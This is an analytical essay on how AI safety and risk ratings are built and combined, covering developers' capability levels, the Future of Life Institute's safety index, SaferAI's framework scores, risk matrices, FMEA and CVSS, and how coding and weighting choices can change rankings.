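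OpenAI has only one completed wait between High and Critical, and no statistical method can infer much from it. Even under the simplest assumption, that the chance of reaching Critical is the same every day, a single wait of 208 days is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from about 56 days to 22 years (95% confidence interval). Data from more developers would help only if their levels meant the same thing, and developers that learn from each other's methods are not independent cases.

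The dates are also imprecise. Developers rate models when they test or launch them, so a capability may have appeared at any time since the previous round of tests. The February rating was precautionary, and if a model first demonstrably reached High only later, the time from a demonstrated High to Critical was less than 208 days. Stricter testing can also make a date earlier.

Changes in the definitions are the most serious confounder. If a developer loosens its definition of High, models will reach it sooner without having improved any faster. OpenAI revised its levels in April 2025, which makes waiting times from before and after that date hard to compare, and the further revision reported in August 2026 could cause the same problem for later waiting times. Analysts could re-rate older models under the current definition if enough test results survive. Otherwise they can treat a redefined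 level as a new one and censor the old one, meaning they stop counting its waiting time at the date of the change. But survival methods usually assume that the reason for censoring is unrelated to how close the event was. A company that rewrites a level because its next model is about to reach it breaks that assumption, and the estimated waits will be too long.

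## Averaging grades across domains, criteria and reviewers

An overall safety grade for a company combines ratings of different things by different people. Averaging the ratings of one model's test runs already requires an assumption about how far apart the categories are. An overall grade also requires assuming that the categories mean the same thing in every domain, so that a C for whistleblower protection can be added to a C for controlling future AI systems. The Future of Life Institute publishes enough detail about its index of company safety practices for readers to check how much the ranking depends on each assumption.

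### From seven reviewers to one number

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. The index's web page gives codes only for the five whole letters, but the full report uses the finer American scale, with 4.3 for A+, 4.0 for A, 3.7 for A−, 3.3 for B+, and so on down to 0.7 for D− and 0 for F. Most steps are 0.3 or 0.4, but the step from F to D− is 0.7. With thirteen grades, the coding includes eleven choices about relative spacing.

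Each domain counts equally, even though some reviewers did not grade all of them. One reviewer's letter grade in a domain therefore makes up 1/42 of a company's overall score if all seven reviewers graded that domain, but 1/18 if only three did.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential and publishes one letter grade for each company in each domain. The table gives these letter grades, their average under the institute's coding, and the overall score it published.

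| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of the letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 1.95 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 (D+) |
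| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.68 | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.23 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.12 | 0.33 (F) |

The published score is higher than the average of the letter grades for all nine companies, probably because the institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade. A C+ would then cover scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, which would explain why Anthropic gets a C+ for 2.66 although that is closer to a B−. The same rule fits the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), where a score of 0.62 was an F and 1.76 a C−. An F covers the widest range, from 0 up to 0.7, so letter grades are least precise for the weakest companies.

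### Sorting the letters

If a letter grade means the same thing in every domain, an analyst can ignore the domains and sort each company's six grades from best to worst.

| Company | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B | B− | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D+ | D+ | D− | F |
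| Alibaba Cloud | C− | D | D− | D− | F | F |
| Z.ai | C− | D | D− | F | F | F |
| xAI | D | D | D− | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | D− | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | D− | F | F | F | F | F |

In every column, the letters stay the same or get worse from top to bottom, and each company has a worse letter than the one above it in at least one column. Each company therefore stochastically dominates all those below it, and its six letters have a higher average than theirs under any numeric coding that gives better letters higher numbers. This order agrees with the institute's ranking for 35 of the 36 pairs among the nine companies. Most of the ranking therefore doesn't depend on the distance between a C and a B, which nobody has established.

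The exception is Z.ai, which the institute ranks just above Alibaba Cloud, with 0.88 against 0.87. Their letters are the same in five domains, and in governance Alibaba has a D− and Z.ai an F, so no coding of the published letters could put Z.ai ahead. Z.ai can still have the higher score because the letters are rounded from the reviewers' average grades. For example, the governance grades might have averaged 0.65 for Z.ai, an F, and 0.70 for Alibaba, a D−, while the risk assessment grades averaged 0.50 for Z.ai and 0.39 for Alibaba, both Fs. If the other four domains were tied, Z.ai would lead by 0.06 points in total, or 0.01 after dividing by six.

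A lead of 0.01 is too small to support a ranking. If all seven reviewers graded each domain and one of them raised a single grade for Alibaba from F to D−, the company's overall score would rise by 0.7/42, or about 0.017, and it would probably move ahead.

Sorting the letters tests only the second round of averaging. The first round used the same coding, and another coding could have produced different domain letters. Suppose three reviewers give one company a B and two Ds, and another two Cs and a D. Both average 1.67, a D+. If a B counted as 3.3 instead of 3.0, the first company would average 1.77 and get a C−, while the second would keep its D+. Checking for such cases would require the individual grades, which the institute could publish without the reviewers' names.

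### Does a C mean the same in every domain?

The order of the letters is easier to defend than the assumption that they are comparable across domains. The current-harms domain covers demonstrated results, such as scores on safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents. Reviewers assessed published policies for the safety frameworks domain, and judged how well companies are preparing for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities for the existential safety domain. The absolute grading standards should help, but benchmark results and the quality of a plan have no common unit of measurement.

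The grades are also much lower in some domains than in others. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is the highest letter grade in the table, while no company got more than a D+ for existential safety. The companies may really be much worse at existential safety, or the reviewers may have applied a stricter standard there. Different reviewers graded different domains, so some of the gap could also come from harsh or lenient reviewers. Statistical models can partly correct for this if the same reviewers grade several domains.

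An analyst who doubts that the letters are comparable has to allow a separate coding for each domain. One company is then certain to come out ahead only if its letter is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. Of the 36 pairs, 30 pass this test in the same order as the institute's ranking. Alibaba also passes it against Z.ai, which is the opposite of the published order. The other five pairs have no fixed order:

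| Pair | Better letter for the first company | Better letter for the second company |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Z.ai | Risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing | Current harms |
| Meta and Alibaba Cloud | Risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing | Current harms |
| Z.ai and xAI | Current harms | Risk assessment, safety frameworks |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | Current harms, governance | Risk assessment, safety frameworks |
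| xAI and DeepSeek | Risk assessment, safety frameworks, information sharing | Current harms |

The top three places do not depend on how the domains are weighted, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in that order in every domain, apart from ties, and always ahead of the other six companies. Among those six, five of the 15 comparisons depend on how much current harms should count. xAI has an F in that domain, which the institute links to reports that xAI's chatbot mass-produced sexual images of children and that people used it to create fake nude pictures. But in the other five domains, xAI's grades are never worse than Z.ai's.

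Changing the domain weights can reverse a ranking, but the weights required may be implausible. Under the institute's coding, Meta's letter grades are better than Z.ai's by a total of 3.9 points in four domains and worse by 1.0 in current harms. Z.ai would overtake Meta only if a point in current harms counted more than 3.9 times as much as a point in the other domains. Someone who thinks documented harm matters far more than written policies might accept that weight, but most readers probably wouldn't. Unlike Google DeepMind's lead over Meta, Meta's lead over Z.ai depends on a judgment about priorities, though a reasonable one.

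### Ratios and small changes

The scores don't show that Anthropic is twice as safe as Meta, even though its 2.66 is about twice Meta's 1.32. The ratio depends on scoring an F as 0. If an F counted as 1 and every other grade also went up by one, the scores would be 3.66 and 2.32, a ratio of about 1.6. Even an interval scale would not support a claim about ratios, and the grades have not been shown to form one. An F also doesn't mean that a company does nothing for safety. Alibaba gets an F for risk assessment, although the institute credits it with disclosing more than its peers about misaligned behaviour.

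Small changes in score can also look important when they cross a boundary between letter grades. OpenAI had a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December. The following July it scored 2.28, 0.02 below the start of the C+ range, and the institute's table shows a C with a downward arrow. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C, but the text of the July report gives the same score as a C+. The C is consistent with the institute's rounding. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+, but it would also raise Anthropic to a B−.

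If all seven reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI received 42 grades, and raising about three of them by one step, for example from C to C+, would have kept the company at C+. Over the same period, Alibaba's score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, but its letter grade stayed at D−. The arrows therefore partly reflect how close a company was to a grade boundary in December.

The panel and the evidence also changed between the editions. Eight reviewers graded 35 indicators in December. By July, two of them had left and one new reviewer had joined, and the institute had added two indicators on current harms, covering major incidents and military use. These changes alone could move a score by a few hundredths. OpenAI's domain grades are more informative than its overall slip from C+ to C. They fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and rose in current harms and existential safety.

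The ranks are even more sensitive. In December, xAI, Z.ai and Meta ranked fourth, fifth and sixth with scores of 1.17, 1.12 and 1.10, so Meta was only 0.07 behind fourth place. Meta later rose to fourth as its score increased by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52.

The institute also writes that OpenAI "now leads" in risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same C+. OpenAI may be slightly ahead in the unpublished averages, and two reviewers singled it out for covering the broadest range of risks. Despite the new lead, OpenAI's grade in this domain fell from the B it received in December, as did Anthropic's.

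### Sixty-five criteria scored in percent

Another approach is to split the judgment into many small ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing them. One criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer, and another is whether it commits to halting development when it can't put adequate controls in place.

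Each criterion gets one of seven percentages, each of which stands for a verbal description. A criterion gets 0% if the policy doesn't mention it, 10% if it is "barely acknowledged", 25% if it is partially addressed, 50% if moderately and 75% if well addressed, 90% if the treatment is excellent, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Stelling and colleagues chose smaller steps near the ends because they thought it especially important to distinguish a missing commitment from a minimal one. That is a reason for having a 10% category, but it doesn't show that a bare mention deserves a fifth of the score for a moderate treatment.

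Stelling and colleagues then weighted each criterion by importance and calculated weighted averages, with each group counting for a quarter of the total. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere was last with 8%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, a difference they attribute partly to Meta's more explicit commitments to modelling threats and DeepMind's more discretionary wording.

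They published every score, so a reader can check Meta's lead over DeepMind in risk identification, 23.2% to 22.4%. DeepMind scored 75%, or "well addressed", for covering the main risks described in the literature, a criterion that makes up a fifth of the group's grade. If "well addressed" counted as 80% instead, DeepMind would rise to 23.4% and overtake Meta, which has no score above 50% in this group and so would stay at 23.2%.

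That change doesn't alter the overall order, because the criteria scored at 75% have a similar total weight for both companies across all 65 criteria. Some other modest recodings do alter it. The table gives the exceedance shares for the two policies, with each criterion counted by its weight.

| Weighted share of criteria scored | Meta, risk identification | DeepMind, risk identification | Meta, all criteria | DeepMind, all criteria |
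|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 77.6% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Above 10% | 57.6% | 36.0% | 46.2% | 40.2% |
| Above 25% | 27.2% | 20.0% | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| Above 50% | 0% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Neither company dominates the other. DeepMind's policy at least mentions more of what Stelling and colleagues looked for, while Meta's more often goes beyond a bare mention. Calculated directly from the individual criteria, the totals are 20.8% for Meta and 20.4% for DeepMind. If "barely acknowledged" counted 20 instead of 10, which is still below the 25 for "partially addressed", DeepMind would lead by 23.7% to 22.9%. (Some intermediate scores in the published table don't quite match their parts. Using them would widen Meta's original lead to about 0.7 points, but DeepMind would still overtake it under this recoding.)

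Changing the weights can also put DeepMind ahead. It leads in risk treatment, by 27% to 20%, and trails in the other three groups, so raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 35% and reducing the others equally reverses the order. The one-point difference therefore depends on the coding and the weights, and careful assessors could easily disagree about both. Anthropic's lead over Cohere doesn't depend on the coding, because whenever either company has scores above a given category, Anthropic has the larger weighted share above it.

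The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Meta and DeepMind in the opposite order. They used SaferAI's indicators for the safety-frameworks domain but did their own grading, and gave DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Both companies had revised their policies by then, so the disagreement could reflect changes in the policies, the graders or the scoring method.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score any company got on each criterion and averaging these scores with the usual weights. The result is 54%, which they describe as triple the median company's 18%. This factor of three depends on the coding in the same way as the ratio of Anthropic's grade to Meta's. The ceiling is more useful as a list of commitments that at least one company has already made and others could copy.

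Splitting the assessment into 65 criteria leaves the problem of spacing and adds the problem of weights. But it lets readers see which judgments produced the total and replace those they reject. With the institute's grades, they can do this only for the last step.

### Different summaries at different levels

An analyst can use different summary statistics within one analysis. The American standards agency NIST (2025) combined averages, medians and maximums in a pilot of its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Testers used the applications to plan meals, find travel information or learn about television series without spoilers. Some testers tried to make the applications break their rules, others used them normally, and NIST ran a fixed set of prompts.

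The results go into a "measurement tree" with the data at the bottom and the overall risk score at the top. Each branching point has a score from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. *Branching Out* (2025), which presents the method, lets designers choose a summary function for each level. It uses the pilot trees to describe systems, not to rank them.

NIST's example scores are consistent with averaging annotators' judgments at the lower levels, taking the median of ordinary testers' questionnaire answers, and using the highest score from the three types of testing as the overall score. The meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 when testers tried to break its rules, and 2.80 in ordinary use, so its overall score was 6.30. The average of the three would have been 4.16 and the median 3.39.

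Taking the highest score keeps two mild results from hiding a severe one. But the lower levels still depend on the numbers NIST assigned to ordered answers, and taking the highest score at the top level treats a 6.30 with fixed prompts as worse than any lower score in ordinary use. NIST warns against comparing the example applications, which had different tasks, and plans to add weights and estimates of uncertainty.

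### The highest, the lowest and the middle rating

Some rules avoid numbers by choosing the highest, lowest or middle rating, and each rule ignores different information. The chosen category stays the same if all the ratings are recoded in a way that preserves their order.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, set a model's overall risk level at the highest of its ratings in four areas, each rated low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas, so its overall rating was medium. Taking the highest rating makes sense when the risk in a single area is enough to cause a catastrophe. But a model that is high in one area gets the same overall rating as a model that is high in all four. False alarms also become more likely as areas are added. If evaluators had a 5% chance of wrongly rating a harmless model high in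 any one area, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such error would be 19% with four areas and 40% with ten.

Taking the lowest danger rating makes sense when an attack requires several abilities at once. A model that can write an exploit but can't find a target may be no more dangerous than its weakest ability allows. For company grades, where a low letter is bad, taking the lowest grade is the cautious choice. In the institute's table, every company's lowest grade is for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI get a D+, DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Taking the lowest grade would therefore make the other five domains irrelevant and hide the difference between Meta and Mistral.

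The median is less sensitive to a single extreme rating. With six letters, an analyst can take the lower of the two middle ones, which is the fourth column of the sorted table. OpenAI and DeepMind then tie at C, and the four companies from Z.ai down to Mistral tie at F. Such ties are common when one category summarizes several. The median also ignores how far the other ratings are from it, so a company with three As and three Fs would get an F, the same as a company with six Fs.

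Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed majority judgment to break these ties without assigning numbers. They designed it for elections and juries in which judges grade every candidate using the same set of words. A candidate's majority grade is the median, or the lower of the two middle grades when the number of judges is even. If two candidates tie, the organisers remove one copy of that grade from each candidate's list and find the new middle grade. They repeat this until the middle grades differ.

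Removing one C each from OpenAI and DeepMind leaves five grades per company. OpenAI's are B−, C+, C+, C and D+, with a median of C+. DeepMind's are B−, C+, C, C− and D, with a median of C, so OpenAI ranks higher. The method ranks all nine companies in the same order as the sorted table, because each company in the table dominates the next.

Majority judgment is probably more useful for combining reviewers than domains. Balinski and Laraki argued that it gives judges less reason to exaggerate. If one of seven reviewers lowers a company's grade from a D to an F to pull down the overall result, the average falls by 0.14, but the majority grade doesn't change if it was already above a D. Majority judgment also limits the effect of a reviewer who is sincere but unusually harsh.

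A drawback of majority judgment is that a narrow majority can override strong opinions on the other side. Suppose one company gets four Cs and three Fs, and another gets three As and four Ds. The majority grade is C for the first and D for the second, so the first wins, even though three reviewers failed it and none failed the second. Under the institute's coding, the averages are 1.14 and 2.29, which puts the second company ahead. An analyst who prefers the second company must believe that the distance from C to A matters, and majority judgment is designed to avoid assumptions about the spacing between grades.

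All of these rules still assume that categories are comparable across domains, or across reviewers when the rule combines reviewers' grades. For example, Meta and Z.ai tie on their best letter, a C−, which Meta received for safety frameworks and Z.ai for current harms. If a C− is harder to earn in one of those domains than in the other, the tie doesn't show that the two companies' best results are equally good. The lowest letter, the median and the majority grade have the same problem, since an analyst has to put letters from different domains in one order before choosing among them.

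OpenAI's current policy largely avoids this problem because it sets safeguards area by area and gives the model no overall risk level. It therefore provides no way to rank a model that is High only in biology against one that is High only in cybersecurity.

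## Multiplying likelihood and severity scores

Risk assessors often rate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, then combine the two ratings. They usually do this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a colour, and according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, green means "acceptable", yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible" and red means the risk needs mitigation. Many organisations also number the categories from 1 to 5, multiply the two numbers, and act on any risk above a set score. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, lists other uses of the matrix, such as justifying a proposal and showing that a safety measure has reduced a risk.

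Multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score resembles calculating an expected loss, which is the probability of a loss times its size. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000. That calculation is valid because probabilities and dollars are both on ratio scales. Category numbers from 1 to 5 record only an order, so their product is not an expected loss.

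### When the order of two risks flips

Suppose one risk has likelihood 2 and severity 3, and another has likelihood 1 and severity 5. Multiplying gives scores of 6 and 5, so a rule that requires action at 6 or above applies only to the first. Recoding the top severity category from 5 to 10 keeps the categories in the same order, but the second risk then scores 10 and ranks above the first.

In general, when one risk is more likely and the other more severe, the more severe one scores higher exactly when

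(its severity code ÷ the other's severity code) > (the other's likelihood code ÷ its likelihood code).

In the example, the severity ratio is 5/3 under the first coding and 10/3 under the second, while the likelihood ratio is 2 under both. Rankings by product depend on the ratios between codes, whereas rankings by weighted average depend only on the differences. A recoding that leaves the ranking by average unchanged can therefore reverse the ranking by product. For example, when categories are numbered from 1 to 5, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 2 scores 4. If the analyst numbers the categories from 0 to 4 instead, the same two risks score 0 and 1.

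If one risk is rated at least as high as another on both scales, and higher on at least one, it gets the higher score under any increasing coding with positive numbers. This fixes the order of 200 of the 300 pairs of cells in a five-by-five grid. In the other 100 pairs, each risk is rated higher on one scale, and the analyst can make either one score higher by choosing the codes.

### Why tenfold categories should be added

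Organisations sometimes define each category as ten times the one before, as in this example:

| Category | Probability in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | $100 million |

A risk in likelihood category *i* and severity category *j* has a probability of 10^(*i* − 6) and a loss of 10^(*j* + 3) dollars. Its expected loss is therefore

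10^(*i* − 6) × 10^(*j* + 3) = 10^(*i* + *j* − 3) dollars.

The category numbers are logarithms of likelihood and severity, apart from a constant shift, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. Each extra point in the sum makes the expected loss ten times larger. The risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 has an expected loss of $100, and the one with likelihood 1 and severity 5 has an expected loss of $1,000. Multiplying the category numbers gives 6 for the first risk and 5 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order.

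Such outright reversals are rare. In a five-by-five grid, the product and the sum put only 4 of the 300 pairs in opposite orders, and each of those pairs has one risk rated 1 and 5 and another rated 2 and 3. The product also gives different scores to risks with the same expected loss. Likelihood 1 with severity 5, 2 with 4, and 3 with 3 all have an expected loss of $1,000, but their products are 5, 8 and 9. A rule that requires action at a score of 8 or more would ignore only the first, the unlikely catastrophe. The product also understates large differences. The worst cell scores 25 times as much as the mildest, although its expected loss is 100 million times as large.

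Simple addition works only when both scales increase by the same ratio at each step. The likelihood categories in the UK's National Risk Register increase fivefold at each step. If an analyst combined them with severity categories that increase tenfold, each likelihood step should count for log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7, of a severity step.

Tenfold categories are also coarse. BCS's *Risk assessment frames of reference* points out that such categories put losses of $12,000 and $95,000 in the same class. If the likelihood categories are equally wide, two risks in one cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. A risk can also have nearly ten times the expected loss of another whose summed score is one point higher. The sums must differ by at least two points to guarantee that the risk with the higher score has the larger expected loss.

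### Cox's results

The risk analyst Tony Cox gave the standard mathematical criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He asked how well the colours of a matrix can agree with a quantitative measure of risk, such as probability times loss, and set out three requirements. *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, summarizes them: every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small change in probability or impact must not turn a green risk red, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as possible.

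The first requirement, which Cox called weak consistency, rules out the many matrices in which a green cell shares an edge with a red one. Suppose the two cells have the same severity category but neighbouring likelihood categories. Near the shared edge, the probabilities on the two sides are almost equal, but the severities can lie anywhere in the category. A green risk with a severity near the top of the category can then be larger than a red risk with a severity near the bottom.

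Weak consistency also limits how a matrix can rate rare catastrophes. If the lowest likelihood category extends down to zero, every cell in it contains risks that are almost zero, however severe the harm, so none of those cells can be red without violating weak consistency. An organisation that wants to rate an unlikely catastrophe as red needs to set a lower bound on that category, for example 1 in 100,000, so that the cell no longer contains negligible risks.

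Even well-coloured matrices guarantee correct comparisons for only a few pairs of risks. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, lists this limitation among Cox's findings, along with the finding that matrices can give very different risks the same rating.

For example, a two-by-two matrix might split probability and severity, each running from 0 to 1, at 0.5. It rates a risk Low if both values are in the lower half, High if both are in the upper half, and Medium otherwise. Low risks have products up to 0.25, High risks have products from 0.25 to 1, and Medium risks can have any product from 0 to 0.5. The ratings are therefore certain to order two risks correctly by product only when one is Low and the other is High. If probability and severity are independent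 and uniformly distributed, 12.5% of pairs meet this condition, and in another 37.5% both risks have the same rating.

The remaining half of the pairs each include one Medium risk, and the matrix orders most of them correctly. It gets about 17% of Low–Medium pairs and 2% of Medium–High pairs wrong, and these errors make up about 5% of all pairs. Cox's low percentage is therefore a limit on what the matrix guarantees, and the matrix's usual performance can be much better.

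Eight to Late (2009) explains that a risk matrix can do worse than a random ranking when probability and severity are negatively correlated. Suppose the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated Low and has a product of 0.14. One with a probability of 0.10 and a severity of 0.65 is rated Medium, but its product is only 0.065. Among these risks, every Low risk has a product of at least 0.125, and every Medium risk has a smaller one. The matrix therefore puts every Low–Medium pair in the wrong order, whereas a random ranking would get about half of them right.

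In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox wrote that risk matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together, but that negative correlation "may be common in practice". AI harms plausibly fit this pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day while mass-casualty misuse would be rare. But a negative correlation alone doesn't make a matrix worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu built a matrix for infections from tainted blood transfusions and compared its ratings with risks estimated from actual records. They confirmed Cox's concern in principle but found that it had limited scope in their data.

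Most of the papers that JPT discusses also coloured their matrix cells inconsistently, an avoidable fault that left some red cells representing smaller risks than some yellow ones. There was no scientific method for choosing the ranges, so many engineers took them from company documents.

### Three scores in one product

Douglas Hubbard, a measurement consultant, extended the criticism from matrices to risk scores in general, first on his own and then with Dylan Evans in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010). They argued that the benefit users see in such scores is probably illusory in most cases. Hubbard did not object to every simple formula. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) explains that a simple linear score can outperform intuition if its predictions have been checked against outcomes. Most risk scores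 in common use have not been checked this way.

In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers list the ways a part or process could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. This number ranges from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values.

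Because the three ratings count equally, mild and grave failures can tie. A failure with severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 5 scores 90, and so does one with severity 3, occurrence 6 and detection 5. The effect of changing one rating also depends on the other two. Lowering detection from 5 to 4 removes 81 points if severity and occurrence are both 9, but only 4 points if they are both 2. The ratings give no basis for concluding that the improvement is worth about twenty times as much in the first case, although an engineer may well want to fix the more serious failure first.

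### The argument over CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has a similar problem, but its more complicated formula makes the problem harder to see. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. According to the *User guide* for version 3.1, the payment-card industry requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

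Version 3.1 rates a flaw's effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system as None, Low or High, and codes these as 0, 0.22 and 0.56. If the three codes are *a*, *b* and *c*, and the flaw affects only the vulnerable component, its impact is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)].

The formula adds up to 3.89 points for how easy the flaw is to exploit, then rounds the total up to one decimal place. Among flaws that get the full 3.89 points, one with a High effect on confidentiality and no other effect scores 7.5, and one with a Low effect on all three properties scores 7.3. If Low counted as 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second flaw would score 7.6 and rank above the first.

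Some of the strongest criticism of CVSS came from Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handles reports of software flaws. In *Desperately Seeking Severity*, Manion (2017) felt bad about criticizing the system because he had contributed to it as a member of its working group. In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) argued that organisations misuse CVSS to measure risk, although it measures technical severity, and that its scoring formula has no formal or empirical justification.

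The maintainers had some basis for their numbers. Reid, Mell and Scarfone (2007) document rules for ordering flaws and seven successive versions of the base equation in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History*. Mell, Spring and colleagues later compared the version 3 equation with the maintainers' own judgments in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* and found a close but imperfect match. This is evidence against the charge that the formula was arbitrary, but it shows agreement with experts' opinions of severity, which may differ from the harm that flaws cause.

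For version 3.1, the maintainers clarified the standard without major changes to the formulas. For version 4.0, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) replaces the equation with expert comparisons of flaws from 270 groups. FIRST used these judgments to order the groups by severity, then fitted them to the scale from 0 to 10. The fitting still determines the distances between scores, so the step from 7 to 8 needn't represent as much severity as the step from 8 to 9.

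### Crossed scores for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from nuclear power and aerospace to AI. Assessors trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm in society, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. Because historical data is scarce, they use wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

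Bands of this kind support more arithmetic than bare labels do. If each band on both scales is ten times the one below it, an analyst can compare two risks by expected harm by adding each risk's likelihood and severity band numbers. To combine several risks, the analyst has to convert the sums back into quantities first. For example, ten risks that each have a sum of 5 have the same total expected harm as one risk with a sum of 6. Averaging unequal sums understates the average expected harm. Sums of 2 and 6 average 4, but the average expected harm of the two risks corresponds to a sum of about 5.7, because the larger risk accounts for nearly all of it. The bands are still experts' estimates, and correct arithmetic can't fix an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

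According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience selected 57 biological AI tools from 1,131 and rated each one's misuse-relevant capabilities and its maturity and availability. They then combined these ratings into a composite score. Red tools (23%) fall under "recommended action", Amber tools (26%) fall under "consider action", and the rest need no immediate action.

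The rule for combining such ratings matters most for tools that rate high on one property and low on the other. Suppose assessors rate capability and availability from 1 to 3. One tool gets a 3 for capability and a 1 for availability, and another gets two 2s. Adding the ratings produces a tie at 4. Multiplying them puts the second tool ahead, 4 to 3, while taking the higher rating puts the first ahead. Multiplication would make sense if a tool that nobody can obtain posed no danger, but then the lowest availability rating should be 0, and assessors would have to be sure the tool could not leak.

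Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, report that the index doesn't name the 57 tools, which they interpret as a precaution against misuse. Readers could still check a rule for combining ratings if they had a table showing how many tools received each pair of ratings.

Such a table would also help interpret Zakaria's finding that over 60% of the tools in the index's top group are open source. If easy access raises a tool's composite score, open-source tools will be overrepresented in that group even if they are no more capable than the rest. To find out whether the most capable tools are also the most open, an analyst would have to compare the two ratings before combining them.

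RAND has also published a report, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. It says its planned online calculator will account for deployment choices and give developers a "calibrated" result, but won't serve as a safety certificate. There are few known cases of misuse to calibrate against. Agreement with expert reviewers is a more realistic target, but it would leave the calculator in the same position as the CVSS equation.

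A developer who receives only a single score also has little chance of noticing a problem with the coding, while someone who sees a full ranking may spot a tool that seems misplaced. The developer therefore needs to see the ratings and the combining rule as well.

### Keeping the matrix and dropping the arithmetic

Risk matrices remain popular for practical reasons. Julian Talbot values them because they present complex information concisely and produce timely results in facilitated workshops. A shared grid also gives engineers, managers and lawyers common terms, so if one rates a risk "unlikely" and another "likely", they have a specific disagreement to discuss. When nobody has usable probabilities, sorting risks into rough groups may be the only way to decide which to examine first.

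In his reply to Cox, Julian Talbot accepts the mathematical findings within their scope but objects that the matrices Cox studied had poorly defined categories. Better definitions would reduce disagreements about where a risk belongs, but they would not narrow the cells or remove the errors that come from negative correlation.

The layout of a matrix can also help. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a design whose cells grow as the risk increases. The UK used this design in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study with members of the public, people using it correctly answered only 11 of 18 questions about which risk was worse, though this was more than with an ordinary matrix.

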